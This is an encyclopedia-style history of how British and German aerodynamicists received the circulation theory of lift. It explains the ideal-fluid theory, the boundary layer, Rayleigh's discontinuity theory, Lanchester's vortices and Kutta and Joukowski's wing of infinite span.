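# The reception of the circulation theory of lift in Britain and Germany

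## Lift, drag and the ideal fluid

The circulation theory of lift attributes the upward force on a wing to a circulating component of the airflow around it, which speeds up the air above the wing and slows the air below. Engineers and mathematicians working mainly in Germany developed the theory between 1902 and 1919, and engineers still use it. British specialists knew of the German work early but found it unattractive. They thought instead that the air broke away at the front and back edges of the wing and left a wake in between, and they did not accept the German theory as the better one until about 1926. David Bloor, a sociologist of science at the University of Edinburgh, set out the puzzle in these terms in the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science's *Rival Theories of Aerofoil, 1904–26*.

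While the dispute continued, manufacturers built tens of thousands of aeroplanes without worrying about why wings worked, as the magazine *Flying* remarked in an article on Bloor's history of the episode, *The Enigma of the Aerofoil* (2011). The two communities disagreed about a theory that gave good numbers from a premise everyone knew to be false, that air has no friction. They argued in the language of fluid mechanics, which was much older than the aeroplane.

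### The forces on a wing

The pressure of the air pushes at right angles to a wing's surface, and its friction pulls along the surface. Over the whole wing, these add up to a single force, as John Anderson explains in Physics Today (2005), and engineers split that force into two parts. Drag is the part in the direction of the oncoming air, and it holds the aeroplane back. Lift is the part at right angles to the oncoming air, which is straight up in level flight.

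Lift and drag both depend on the incidence, the angle α between the aerofoil (the wing, or its cross-section) and the oncoming air. Lift grows with incidence while the angle is small. Past a certain angle it drops sharply and the wing stalls. The angle is partly a matter of convention, since it depends on which line through the aerofoil one measures from. Engineers usually took the chord, roughly the line from front edge to back edge. Munk (1921), in *Absolute Coefficients and the Graphical Representation of Aerofoil Characteristics*, complained that the definition of the chord was not clear in all cases and failed entirely for a twisted wing.

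To compare a model in a wind tunnel with a full-sized aeroplane, one has to strip out the effects of size, speed and air density. The lift coefficient does this:

C_L = L / (½ρU²S)

Here L is the lift, ρ the density of the air, U its speed and S the area of the wing. For air of density 1.2 kilograms per cubic metre moving at 30 metres per second, ½ρU² is 540 newtons per square metre. At that speed, a wing of 20 square metres that lifts 5,400 newtons has a lift coefficient of 0.5.

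A British report of the period would have given the same wing a lift coefficient of 0.25. British and American engineers divided by ρU²S rather than ½ρU²S, so their coefficients are half the German ones. Anyone who compares the two countries' figures without correcting for this will think that German wings lifted twice as well. Munk, who worked for the US National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, wanted every country to adopt the German form. He argued that ½ρU² is an actual pressure, the "dynamical pressure" that an open tube facing the wind registers, whereas ρU² has no physical meaning except as twice that pressure.

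### The ideal fluid

An ideal fluid has no friction and constant density. No such fluid exists, but at flying speeds air comes close to it in most places. Ludwig Prandtl, who led the German work from the University of Göttingen, defended the approximation for American readers in *Applications of Modern Hydrodynamics to Aeronautics*. He argued that friction forces in air and water are very small compared with inertial forces, which are the forces needed to speed the fluid up or turn it. Changes in density also matter little, since a body moving at 80 metres per second compresses the air in front of it by about 3 per cent. He made an exception for propeller blades, which move much faster.

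Theorists prefer to hold the wing still and let the air blow past, which changes none of the forces so long as the speed is steady. A streamline is a line that follows the direction of the flow at every point. Air cannot pass through the wing, so the wing's surface is itself made up of streamlines. Along any one streamline of a steady ideal flow, the pressure p and the local speed V obey Bernoulli's relation:

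p + ½ρV² = constant

By Bernoulli's relation, the pressure of the air falls where the air speeds up and rises where it slows. At the point on the nose of a body where the air stops, the pressure exceeds that of the undisturbed stream by ½ρU². This is the largest possible rise, because the speed cannot fall below zero. The relation sets no such limit on the fall in pressure. Prandtl mentions reductions of three times ½ρU² and more over convex surfaces, and a reduction of three times means that the air there is moving at twice the speed of the stream. For a wing to produce lift, then, the air has to move faster over the top than underneath.

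To find the speeds, theorists nearly always assumed that the flow was irrotational, meaning that small parcels of fluid travel without spinning. One can then derive the velocity at every point from a single function φ, the velocity potential, much as one derives the slope of a hillside from a map of its heights. Because the density is constant, as much fluid must leave any small region as enters it, and this gives

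∂²φ/∂x² + ∂²φ/∂y² + ∂²φ/∂z² = 0

This equation is linear, so the sum of two solutions is another solution. A mathematician can build a complicated flow by adding simple ones, then calculate the pressures from Bernoulli's relation. This convenience was much of the ideal fluid's appeal, and the circulation theory depends directly on it.

### Circulation

Draw a closed loop in the fluid and divide it into short steps. For each step, take the part of the velocity that points along the loop and multiply it by the length of the step. The sum over the whole loop is the circulation:

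Γ = ∮ V cos θ ds

where θ is the angle between the velocity and the step ds. The sum has the same form as the one that gives the work done by a force along a path. In a uniform wind it comes to zero, since whatever the loop gains on the way downwind it loses on the way back.

The simplest flow with circulation is a straight vortex, in which the fluid moves in circles round an axis. On a circle of radius r the speed v is the same everywhere and points along the circle, so Γ = 2πr × v, and therefore

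v = Γ/2πr

If Γ is 10 square metres per second, the air moves at about 1.6 metres per second at a distance of one metre from the axis, and at half that speed at two metres. The circulation is the same around a circle at either distance, because the larger circle is twice as long.

This flow is irrotational everywhere except on the axis, although the air moves in circles. The rotation at a point is the circulation round a tiny loop there divided by the loop's area, as the loop shrinks to the point. A loop that does not enclose the axis can be made from two arcs covering the same angle, one at a radius of one metre and the other at two metres, with their ends joined by straight radial lines. The outer arc is twice as long, but the air on it moves at half the speed, so the two arcs contribute equal amounts to the circulation. These amounts cancel because the loop follows the arcs in opposite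 directions. The radial lines contribute nothing, since the air crosses them at right angles. The circulation is still zero when such a loop shrinks to a point, so the rotation there is zero too.

A flow of this kind can be added to a straight stream passing a wing. If the stream runs from left to right and the circulation is clockwise, the two motions reinforce each other above the wing and oppose each other below it. The air therefore moves faster above the wing than below it, so the pressure is lower above, by Bernoulli's relation, and the wing lifts. No parcel of air has to travel round the wing, because the circulating motion is only one part of the combined flow.

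### Why an ideal fluid seemed unable to lift anything

Two old theorems were obstacles to the circulation theory. The older, d'Alembert's paradox, named after the French mathematician Jean le Rond d'Alembert, states that a body in a steady, irrotational stream of ideal fluid experiences no drag. *Genesis of d'Alembert's paradox and analytical elaboration of the drag problem* (Grimberg, Pauls and Frisch, 2008) gives two modern proofs.

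One argument uses the momentum of the fluid inside a very large sphere centred on the body. In a steady flow this momentum is constant, so any force on the body must appear at the sphere's surface, either as pressure or as a difference between the momentum flowing in and the momentum flowing out. Far from the body the stream is almost uniform, and both quantities shrink to zero as the sphere grows. The force on the body, lift as well as drag, is therefore zero. Grimberg and colleagues add in a footnote that the lift need not vanish if there is circulation. The vortex formula shows how lift can survive in a two-dimensional flow. The circulating speed falls off only as 1/r, while the circumference of a circle around the wing grows in proportion to r, so their product stays the same at any distance.

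The other proof uses energy and concerns only drag. Pushing a body against drag takes work, and the energy has to go somewhere. An ideal fluid in smooth motion cannot turn this energy into heat, and an irrotational flow does not carry it off to infinity, so there can be no drag.

Eighteenth-century mathematicians had trouble believing that an ideal fluid exerts no drag on a body moving steadily through it. Leonhard Euler came close to a proof in 1745, in his commentary on a book about gunnery, but he refused to apply the result to water or air and stopped his calculation partway round the body to avoid it. D'Alembert accepted the paradox in 1768 for bodies whose front and rear are mirror images. Adhémar Barré de Saint-Venant stated it for bodies of any shape in 1846 and pointed to the neglect of friction as a cause.

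The zero-drag theorem is roughly right for slender bodies. At Göttingen, Georg Fuhrmann calculated the ideal flow round several airship shapes and measured the pressures on models of them in a wind tunnel. Theory and measurement agreed closely except at the tail, where air slowed by friction kept the pressure from recovering fully. The drag of the good models was no greater than the friction on a flat surface of the same area, and Prandtl called this a "brilliant confirmation" of the theorem. That was somewhat generous, because unbalanced pressure, which should be zero according to the theorem, still made up more than half of the drag on the model with the least drag. But that model's total drag was only about a twentieth of the dynamic pressure times the largest cross-section.

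The other theorem, which William Thomson (later Lord Kelvin) published in 1869, is that the circulation round a loop made of the same particles of ideal fluid never changes as the loop drifts and stretches. Only a force that pushes the fluid consistently round the loop could change the circulation. Pressure cannot do that in a fluid of uniform density, because it returns to its starting value after one full circuit. Friction could, but an ideal fluid has none.

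Together, Kelvin's theorem and the momentum argument seem to make flight impossible. Before an aeroplane starts, the air is at rest, so the circulation is zero round every loop, including any loop that surrounds the wing. By Kelvin's theorem, it stays zero when the aeroplane moves off, so circulation was, in the words of *Flying*, "mathematically illegal". By the momentum argument, a wing without circulation has no lift.

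Kelvin's theorem, however, restricts only how circulation changes over time, so it does not rule out a circulation that is already there. As Taha (2026) explains in *A Response to "Application of Gauss's Principle to the Classical Airfoil Lift Problem"*, the steady flow past a wing can be written as a flow without circulation plus Γ times a purely circulating one, and the sum satisfies the steady equations of the ideal fluid for every value of Γ. The equations therefore allow any amount of lift, including none, and do not determine which amount occurs. A usable theory needed a rule to fix Γ, and the Kutta condition supplied one by requiring the air to leave a sharp trailing edge smoothly. The theory also had to explain how the circulation starts, and the British objections were strongest on that point.

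### Friction and the boundary layer

The obvious remedy was to stop pretending that air has no friction. The equations for a fluid with friction had existed since the first half of the nineteenth century. Claude-Louis Navier derived them in 1822 and George Stokes, independently, in 1845. For constant density they read

ρ(∂**v**/∂t + **v**·∇**v**) = −∇p + μ∇²**v**

together with the condition that as much fluid leaves any small region as enters it. Here **v** is the velocity and μ the viscosity, the measure of the fluid's internal friction. The left side is mass times acceleration for a unit volume of fluid, and the right side adds up the forces of pressure and friction on it. With μ set to zero, these viscous equations become those of the ideal fluid.

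Nobody could solve the Navier-Stokes equations for a wing by hand. One difficulty is the term **v**·∇**v**, in which the velocity multiplies its own rate of change from place to place. Because of this term, the sum of two solutions is in general not a solution, so complicated flows can't be built from simple ones. Dropping friction makes the equations easier but leads back to the ideal fluid, and dropping inertia suits only very slow or very sticky flows. Both matter for the flow around a wing. The equations also tie every part of the flow to every other, so one has to solve for the whole field at once. In 1904 Prandtl wrote that two- and three-dimensional problems with both friction and inertia were still unsolved, and he blamed the "unpleasant properties" of the equation, in the wording of *Translation of Prandtl's original paper on the boundary layer* (2026). A quarter of a century later,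 *The Mathematical Problems of Aerodynamics* (1929), a lecture to Britain's Mathematical Association, still reported no complete and unrestricted solution for any case of practical importance. Nobody even knew whether a smooth flow must stay smooth under these equations until 2026, when mathematicians working with AI proved that in three dimensions it can break down in a finite time, as Tao (2026) noted in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*.

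Prandtl got round the difficulty by asking where friction matters. In a ten-minute talk at Heidelberg in August 1904, published in English as *Motion of fluids with very little viscosity* (1928), he answered that a small viscosity can be disregarded except where velocities differ greatly over a short distance or where its effects accumulate. Air sticks to the surface of a wing, but a very short distance away it moves at nearly the speed given by ideal-fluid theory. The thin region in between is the boundary layer. The speed changes so steeply across it that friction there is as strong as inertia, however small the viscosity. Ideal-fluid theory works well outside the layer, while inside it the viscous equations reduce to a simpler set that can be solved step by step downstream from the front of the body. The layer also explains the stall. Towards the rear of a wing the pressure rises again,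 and the air next to the surface, having lost energy to friction, may be too slow to keep moving against it. That air then turns away from the surface and takes the rest of the flow with it. A slender wing largely avoids this at small incidence. Beyond the stalling angle, the flow breaks away from the upper surface and leaves a broad region of nearly dead air, so calculations that assume smooth flow all round the wing no longer apply.

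## Rayleigh's and Lanchester's theories of lift in Britain, 1876 to 1914

In December 1876, thirty years before the first aeroplane flights in Europe, the British physicist John William Strutt, Lord Rayleigh, published a way to calculate a force on a body in an ideal fluid. The article was "On the Resistance of Fluids", and he reprinted it in *Scientific Papers* (1899). Rayleigh thought no part of hydrodynamics perplexed students more than fluid resistance. According to d'Alembert's paradox, an ideal fluid exerts no drag, yet a real stream pushes on an obstacle much too hard for surface friction to explain.

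Rayleigh credited the solution to the German physicist Hermann von Helmholtz. In an ideal fluid, one layer can slip over the next at a different speed. The smooth flows that mathematicians usually calculated exclude this, and they fail at sharp edges, where the fluid would have to turn the corner at infinite speed and under infinite negative pressure. Helmholtz supposed that the fluid breaks away at the edge instead. Gustav Kirchhoff, another German physicist, worked out the resulting flow past a flat plate, and Rayleigh calculated the force on a plate at an angle to the stream. The discontinuity theory, which British specialists later preferred to the German theory of lift, was therefore largely German in origin.

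### Dead air behind a tilted plate

A long flat plate is held at an angle α in a stream of speed U. The air meets the front face, which on a wing is the underside, and divides along a line near the leading edge. One part flows forward to the leading edge and the other back to the trailing edge. At both edges the air leaves in the direction of the plate, and a surface of separation stretches downstream from each. Between the two surfaces lies dead air, which is at rest relative to the plate and at the pressure of the undisturbed stream. The moving air just outside has the same pressure, so by Bernoulli's relation its speed is also U. Mathematicians call these boundaries free streamlines because no solid wall fixes their shape.

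Because nobody knows that shape beforehand, Kirchhoff mapped velocities instead of positions. Only the direction of the flow is known along the plate, and only its speed is known along the free streamlines. On a map of velocities, the plate becomes a straight line and the free streamlines become an arc of a circle, and mathematicians knew how to handle both.

To keep the formulas short, set U and the density of the air to 1, and measure the velocity potential φ from the line where the stream divides. The speed V of the air along the front face is then given by

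1/V = |q| + √(q² − 1), where q = cos α + 1/√φ

Here √φ counts as positive on the side towards the trailing edge and negative on the side towards the leading edge. At the dividing line φ is zero, q is infinite and the air is at rest. At each edge q is 1 or −1, and the air has regained the full speed of the stream. A short strip of the plate has the width dφ/V, and the excess pressure on it is ½(1 − V²). Adding up the strips on both sides of the dividing line gives

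width of the plate = 4/sin⁴α + π/sin³α

total force = π/sin³α

The force acts at right angles to the plate. Dividing it by the width gives the mean pressure, and dividing that by ½ρU² gives the normal force coefficient:

C_N = 2π sin α / (4 + π sin α)

Older treatises gave a very different law. They used only the part of the stream's velocity perpendicular to the plate, U sin α, and squared it, so that the force varied as sin²α. Rayleigh dismissed this argument as worthless because, whatever the angle, the air at the dividing line loses all its speed, so the pressure there rises by the full ½ρU². He also quoted an experiment by the naval engineer William Froude. If someone holds the blade of an oar flat against the water beside a moving boat and then swings it edgeways like a pendulum, the blade becomes much harder to hold. According to the older argument, the edgeways motion should make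 no difference.

Small angles matter most for a wing. The table compares the two laws with rough modern values for a very long plate in a wind tunnel.

| Incidence | Sine-squared law | Rayleigh's formula | Measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5° | 0.008 | 0.13 | about 0.5 |
| 90° | 1.00 | 0.88 | about 2 |

At 5° Rayleigh's force is about 17 times that given by the older sine-squared law. He saw at once that this was "of vital importance in the problem of artificial flight", since the older law would have required enormous wings. But his figure is still only about a quarter of the real force. By his formula, a wing of 20 square metres moving at 30 metres per second would lift about 1,400 newtons at 5°, roughly enough to support two people but not the aeroplane as well.

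At 90° the formula gives less than half the measured force on a long plate. The error is smaller for a square plate, whose measured coefficient is only a little above 1, because air can also escape round the other two sides.

Rayleigh compared his formula with experiments that Samuel Vince had published in 1798, in which Vince moved plates through water with a whirling machine. Rayleigh was pleased that the forces followed his curve closely, though he added that the experiments were on too small a scale to be quite satisfactory. A more important limitation for flight was that he had scaled his formula so that its largest value was 1. The comparison therefore tested how the force changes with the angle but not how large it is, and a theory that gave half the true force at every angle would also have passed.

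The theory gives too little force because it assumes that the dead air behind the plate is at the pressure of the undisturbed stream. The back of the plate then contributes nothing, and all the force has to come from extra pressure on the front. That extra pressure cannot exceed ½ρU² anywhere, so the force coefficient must stay below 1 at every angle. Rayleigh found that the lift peaks at about 39°, where the formula gives a lift coefficient of only 0.51. Real wings reach more than twice that at much smaller angles, and most of their lift comes from suction on the upper surface, which the discontinuity theory does not predict.

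### What the theory had in its favour

A physicist in 1900 still had good reasons to like Rayleigh's theory. It predicted drag as well as lift without invoking friction. The force is perpendicular to the plate, so the lift coefficient is C_N cos α and the drag coefficient is C_N sin α, and at 5° the lift is about eleven times the drag. The theory also had no adjustable quantity, because the plate's angle and two edges determine the whole flow. The circulation theory needed the Kutta condition to fix the circulation, and it gave no drag for a wing of infinite span in an ideal fluid.

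Some details of Rayleigh's theory also matched experience. He calculated that at small angles the force acts about five-sixteenths of the way back from the leading edge. He noted that shipbuilders hung balanced rudders in much the same position, with the part in front of the pivot about half as wide as the part behind. Flows like the one he described do occur over stalled wings, and the theory was roughly a description of a wing in that state. Sayers (1923), in *Vorticism in Aeronautics*, a series of articles for the British magazine *The Aeroplane*, called this type of flow extremely marked behind badly shaped bodies.

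William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, immediately objected at a meeting in Glasgow that surfaces of separation are unstable, because a slight bulge changes the pressure in a way that enlarges the bulge. Rayleigh agreed but doubted that this mattered for the force. He argued that the surfaces would begin to break up some distance behind the plate, which should hardly affect the pressures on the plate itself. The measurements at 90° are evidence against this argument. In a real wake the surfaces roll up into eddies, which lower the pressure on the back of the plate. Rayleigh's theory leaves out this suction, which is the main reason why his figure is too small.

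Another passage by Rayleigh came closer to the problem with wings. In theory, solid matter could replace part of the dead air without any effect. In practice, Rayleigh wrote, if the solid comes too close to the surface of separation, the fluid between them seems to get sucked out, and the stream then follows the solid. His example was well-designed ships, whose resistance he said comes only from skin friction. A good wing at a small angle is also a body of this kind, though Rayleigh did not draw that conclusion and had no particular reason to in 1876.

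A year later, Rayleigh wrote about the irregular flight of a tennis ball. He added a circulating flow to a straight stream round a cylinder and obtained a sideways force, which is the basic mechanism of the circulation theory. Bloor remarks in his project summary for the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science that some of Rayleigh's other work could have given the British the clue. A lack of the mathematics therefore did not hold them back.

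### The Advisory Committee and Greenhill's report

By 1909 Rayleigh was in his sixties, a Nobel laureate and the obvious choice to lead a government inquiry into flight. Richard Haldane, the Secretary of State for War, was largely responsible for the inquiry. He had studied at Edinburgh and Göttingen and distrusted inventors. According to Bloor's *The Enigma of the Aerofoil* (2011), Haldane had sanctioned secret trials in Scotland of an aeroplane by the British inventor J. W. Dunne, which failed to stay in the air in 1907 and 1908. In May 1909 he declined to buy aeroplanes from the Wright brothers. The decision had some merit, because the Wright machine was unstable and kept its pilot too busy to read a map or take a photograph.

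Haldane wanted theory to lead practice. On 1 December 1908 he told a subcommittee of the Committee of Imperial Defence, the government's main body for military planning, that he had spent the previous Sunday discussing flight with the Cambridge mathematician George Darwin. Darwin had told him that the French were testing models in artificial currents of air, and that much mathematical work remained. Haldane asked for a committee of experts. The Prime Minister announced it to the House of Commons on 5 May 1909, with Rayleigh as president and Richard Glazebrook as chairman, according to Cranfield University's archive of aeronautical reports. The Advisory Committee advised the government on policy and supervised the aeronautical research at the National Physical Laboratory, which Glazebrook directed, but it had no executive powers.

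The National Physical Laboratory stood at Teddington, outside London. The government had founded it in 1900, modelling it on a Berlin physics institute that Helmholtz had led. The Royal Aeronautical Society's *150 years of wind tunnels* describes the laboratory and the army's balloon factory at Farnborough as the two main sites of early British research on flight.

Rayleigh's colleagues on the Committee included George Greenhill, a Cambridge-trained mathematician who had taught artillery officers at Woolwich. Horace Darwin, the brother of George Darwin, made scientific instruments. Arnulph Mallock had once measured pressures inside jets of fluid in Rayleigh's private laboratory. Others came from meteorology, engineering and the armed services. By July 1910, the Prime Minister told Parliament, Captain Murray Sueter of the navy and Mervyn O'Gorman, the superintendent of the balloon factory,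 had also joined (Hansard 1910). F. W. Lanchester, the engineer who had published the rival theory two years before the Committee was formed, was a member from the start until 1920.

Many people in British aviation resented the Committee. Bloor describes critics who thought it held the field back, and he treats the dispute as part of older quarrels between state and industry and between university scientists and "practical men". He quotes the mathematician G. H. Bryan, who regarded every aeroplane as "a collection of unsolved mathematical problems", alongside the aeroplane builder Howard Wright, who considered a successful one "a huge mass of compromise".

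The discontinuity theory was the part of hydrodynamics that seemed ready for use. Greenhill lectured on flight at Imperial College in London in March 1910 and again in 1911, and published the lectures as *The Dynamics of Mechanical Flight* (Greenhill 1912), with a chapter on the theory. For the Committee he wrote the *Report on the Theory of a Stream Line past a Plane Barrier* (1910), 96 pages on the flow past flat surfaces and the discontinuity at their edges, with an application to the aeroplane. Greenhill's barriers were flat, although builders had been curving their wings for years because curved ones lifted better. More elaborate mathematics also could not fix the theory's main defect, which was that dead air at the pressure of the undisturbed stream can't pull a wing upwards, however the barriers are arranged.

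Wind tunnel tests showed that the discontinuity theory gave too little lift. The National Physical Laboratory tested model wings, and any such test at a normal flying angle shows several times the lift that the theory's formula gives for a flat plate. Sayers concluded that the measured lift was very much greater than the theory could explain, and that the flow around wings at ordinary angles did not look like the flow in the theory. According to the publisher's summary of Bloor's book, the British resisted the circulation theory for more than a decade after they discovered the failings of their own. Since they accepted it in about 1926, they must have known by roughly 1915 that the discontinuity theory underestimated lift.

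The Committee could give up on the discontinuity theory as a source of numbers and still regard it as the right kind of theory, one that needed a better treatment of the wake, because experiments could supply the numbers. A designer who wanted the lift of a new wing could have a model of it measured at Teddington, and the result was more reliable than anything in Greenhill's 96 pages. Bloor calls the British approach in many ways more empirical than the German one.

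### Lanchester's picture of a wing

Frederick Lanchester was an engineer with a very different background from Rayleigh's. He was born in 1868, the son of an architect, and spent three years at what is now Imperial College without taking a degree (Anderson, 2015, *Theoretical Aerodynamics Comes of Age*). He then designed gas engines in Birmingham and later built cars under his own name. He studied flight in his spare time, and in 1891 and 1892 he tested curved wings, unaware that Horatio Phillips in England and Otto Lilienthal in Germany had already done so.

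In the summer of 1894 Lanchester launched model gliders with a catapult from a first-floor window of his house. According to Cummings (2025), in *Frederick W. Lanchester and Aerodynamics*, he made between 20 and 30 flights, and one model flew nearly 300 yards into a gusty wind. He was testing a theory of how a wing could hold up a weight without constantly losing energy. The theory started from the motion of the air around the wing.

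A flat plate falling broadside through still air pushes the air beneath it downwards, and air flows up round its edges to fill the space above. If the plate also moves forward, it keeps running into air that is already rising ahead of it. A well-shaped wing has a curved section whose front edge dips to meet this rising air, which the wing then turns and sends downwards behind it. Relative to the passing stream, the air circulates round the wing, moving up in front, backwards over the top, down behind and forwards underneath. Lanchester called this "peripteral" motion, from the Greek for "round about the wing", and he understood that it makes the air move faster above the wing than below.

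A wing of unlimited span loses energy only to friction. The rising air ahead carries energy towards the wing, which uses it. Lanchester compared the air's motion to a wave that travels with the wing and needs no fresh supply of energy.

An irrotational flow can have circulation round a wing of unlimited span, because a loop drawn round the wing can never slip off it. But one can slide a loop round a finite wing sideways past a tip and shrink it to nothing in the open air. If the air there were free of rotation, the circulation would have to be zero, so circulation round a finite wing requires rotating air somewhere beyond the tips. Lanchester (1907) devoted a section of *Aerodynamics* to this case and proposed that the circulating motion continues backwards from the wing as a pair of vortices, one behind each tip.

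These vortices form because the air under the wing is at a higher pressure than the air above. The lower air drifts outwards towards the tips, while the upper air drifts inwards. When the two layers meet at the trailing edge, they cross at an angle and wrap round each other like the strands of a rope. This happens all along the span, and the many small vortices wind together into two thick "trunks". The sketch of them in Lanchester's book became one of the best-known pictures in aerodynamics.

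As the wing flies on, the trunks grow longer, and the engine must supply the energy in each new stretch. Theodore von Kármán, who had been a student at Göttingen when Lanchester first visited, later credited him with seeing this clearly and with recognising that the energy needed rises as the wing gets shorter and stubbier. Lanchester also worked out how this energy depends on speed. At twice the speed, a wing meets twice as much air each second, so it can support the same weight by giving the air half the downward velocity. The energy left behind in each metre of flight then falls to a quarter, because energy is proportional to the square of velocity.

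Friction does the opposite and grows roughly as the square of the speed, V². The total resistance of an aeroplane of given weight is therefore

D = aV² + b/V²

where a depends on friction and b on the vortices. It is smallest when the two terms are equal, and at that speed the aeroplane covers a given distance on the least fuel. Samuel Langley, the American astronomer and pioneer of flight, had concluded from his experiments that flying faster always takes less power. Lanchester showed that Langley had reached this by treating air friction as negligible. Modern engineers still divide the drag of an aeroplane in essentially this way.

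Prandtl's laboratory at Göttingen tested Lanchester's wing designs in 1912 and 1913 and measured a lift-to-drag ratio of 17. Cummings, following Anderson, puts this 10 per cent above the other models the laboratory had tested by then. In Rayleigh's theory, a flat plate reaches that ratio only at angles below about 3.4°, where its lift coefficient is under 0.09. The test is strong evidence that Lanchester knew how to proportion a wing, but weaker evidence for his account of circulation, because he did not calculate his wings from circulation alone. According to the preface to his book, his design rules combined his picture of the flow with "a hypothesis", mainly an adaptation of Newton's method of counting the momentum that a body gives to the air.

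### The refusal and the quarrel over credit

Lanchester presented his ideas in 1894 in a lecture to the Birmingham Natural History and Philosophical Society. The society did not publish it, and nobody has found a copy. He then revised the paper for a wider audience. Von Kármán wrote that Lanchester submitted it to the Royal Society, which recommended the Physical Society of London. Lanchester described a less formal approach in a 1939 letter, which Cummings prints. He wrote that he showed a draft to John Poynting, a member of the Royal Society's council, hoping for help with his English, and that Poynting suggested the Physical Society. Its referees rejected the paper in 1897. Ten years later Lanchester published the theory in *Aerodynamics*, the first of two volumes on flight.

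Sayers, writing while the British were still arguing about the German theory, treated this history as a scandal. He wrote that leading British authorities had shown Lanchester "a totally undeserved contempt" and that the modern theory was Lanchester's "in all essentials". The Germans, in his view, deserved credit for rescuing and developing it but not for originating it. Lanchester went further in 1939, when he told the secretary of the Royal Society that the refused paper had contained the discovery of the circulation theory. He said the British had accepted the theory only after everybody else, and had then named it after Prandtl, who had added "suitable mathematical embroidery".

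In his 1907 preface, Lanchester describes the refused paper more modestly, as an investigation of peripteral motion, and says that he added the "hydrodynamic interpretation" and rewrote the latter part later. That interpretation connects the motion round a wing with the mathematicians' theory of circulation. He also complained that the referees did not know how to apply Newton's momentum method, which suggests that the paper relied on it. So in the 1890s Lanchester probably had the ideas of rising air in front of the wing and a circulating pattern around it, but less of the circulation theory than he remembered at seventy. This weakens a remark that J. Laurence Pritchard made in 1957. The engineer Richard Southwell had said that the kernel of aerodynamic theory was there to read in 1914, and Pritchard thought one might say 1894, if people had listened to Lanchester.

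Prandtl gave his account in London in 1927, with Lanchester in the audience. He thought the British were quite right to speak of "the Lanchester-Prandtl theory", because Lanchester had started first and had reached an important part of the results independently. But Prandtl insisted that he had thought of their shared ideas before he saw Lanchester's book. Cummings's account includes no document that settles the point. On the published record, Lanchester has a strong claim to the vortices behind a finite wing and the energy needed to maintain them, but a weaker claim to the calculation of lift from circulation, which Martin Kutta in Germany and Nikolai Joukowski in Russia published before his book.

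### Why British readers passed him over

Historians and colleagues have offered many reasons for the neglect, some better than others. Cummings concludes that some or all of them may be right.

The most popular explanation for Lanchester's poor reception in Britain is his vocabulary. He coined enough words to need a glossary. Besides "peripteral", they included "aerodone" for a gliding model, and he also used "sweep" in a sense of his own. Von Kármán thought that this put readers off, while Charles Gibbs-Smith, a historian of aviation, blamed Lanchester's writing in general. To test that criticism, Cummings compared a passage from Lanchester's preface with similar ones from Langley and from Horace Lamb, whose *Hydrodynamics* was the standard British textbook. He found all three hard to read. Moreover, the Germans managed to read Lanchester even though the same strange words were in a foreign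 language.

Social standing may have counted against Lanchester in 1897, when he was a young engine builder without a degree, though Cummings admits that the evidence either way is limited. His standing explains less after 1909, because he then sat on the Advisory Committee with Rayleigh and Greenhill, and the leading British authorities on flight could easily ask him what he meant.

Lanchester could also be difficult. Cummings finds his 1939 letter sarcastic and even rude. He visited Wilbur Wright in France in 1908, and their dealings did not go well. Wright wrote to him in January 1909 that they differed too much to reach agreement "by mere talk", and that he would let practice show who was right. But most of the bitterness in these papers dates from long after the refusal and may well be a result of it. Lanchester's abrasive manner also does little to explain why people who had the book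 got nothing out of it.

The lack of mathematics seems the most serious of these reasons. Lanchester wrote that he had modelled the book on "non-mathematical lines" as far as he could. He took most of the formal hydrodynamics from Lamb and stated his propositions in words. This made the book easier for engineers to read, but it left out what a Cambridge reader would look for first. Rayleigh's theory could be used to calculate a force from an angle. Lanchester proved that a sideways force depends on circulation, but he had no rule for finding how much circulation a particular wing would have, so his theory must have seemed clever but incomplete to a mathematician. When he needed numbers for his designs, he introduced two constants and looked for "plausible values" of them.

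Kelvin's theorem also posed a physical objection to Lanchester's theory. Lanchester acknowledged the problem in a section of his book titled "Difficulty in the case of the Perfect Fluid", and the young Cambridge physicist G. I. Taylor raised the same objection in 1914. Lanchester hoped that friction in real air would produce the circulation that an ideal fluid could not, but he could not show how. British readers had learned the foundations of the discontinuity theory as students, and they could treat its poor numerical results as a problem for further work.

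Prandtl gave his London audience another explanation. He said that Lanchester's treatment was hard to follow because it demanded so much of the reader's intuition, and that the Germans had been better able than the English to understand the book when it appeared, grasping it at once "only because we had been working on similar lines". Prandtl had an interest in saying this, since it also protected his claim to have had the ideas first. But his explanation fits the rest of the evidence better than the complaints about style do. Every reader faced the same vocabulary, missing formulas and author's manners, but those at Göttingen already wanted a theory of this kind and were ready to supply the mathematics themselves.

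## Kutta, Joukowski and the wing of infinite span, 1902 to 1915

Some of the mathematics that British readers found lacking in Lanchester's book was already in print when the book appeared. Martin Kutta, a mathematician in Munich, had calculated the lift of a curved wing in 1902, in the thesis that qualified him to lecture. His teacher Sebastian Finsterwalder had suggested the problem. Kutta first published a three-page summary in an aeronautical magazine, and wrote up the theory at length only when Finsterwalder pressed him again. He published the longer account as *Über eine mit den Grundlagen des Flugproblems in Beziehung stehende zweidimensionale Strömung* (Kutta 1910), on a two-dimensional flow connected with the problem of flight.

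Nikolai Joukowski reached the central theorem independently in Moscow. Ackroyd (2000), in *The United Kingdom's contributions to the development of aeronautics*, lists two of his papers from 1906, one on "annexed vortices" and one on light, elongated bodies that spin as they fall. A spinning body drags air round with it, so it is a natural case in which to look for circulation. Because a wing does not spin, the theory needed another way to determine how much circulation it has.

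Kutta and Joukowski assumed a wing of infinite span with the same cross-section all along it. The flow is then the same at every section along the span, so the problem has only two dimensions. Such a wing has no tips, so the calculation omits the vortices that Lanchester had drawn behind them.

### Infinitely many flows

The velocity of the air around such a wing has the form

**u** = **u**₀ + Γ**u**₁

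where **u**₀ is the flow without circulation and **u**₁ is a purely circulating flow of unit strength. Both run along the surface of the wing, and **u**₁ dies away at a distance, so their sum fits the wing and the oncoming stream whatever Γ may be. Bernoulli's relation then supplies a pressure that satisfies the equations of the ideal fluid.

The simplest case is a circular cylinder of radius a, in a stream that rises at an angle α to the horizontal. The clockwise speed of the air along its surface is

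q = 2U sin(θ − α) + Γ/2πa

where θ is the angle round the circle, starting from the right-hand end. Without circulation, the air comes to rest at two opposite points, one facing the stream and one behind. As Γ grows, both points slide towards the underside. Each position belongs to a legitimate flow with its own lift, and nothing in the equations favours one over another.

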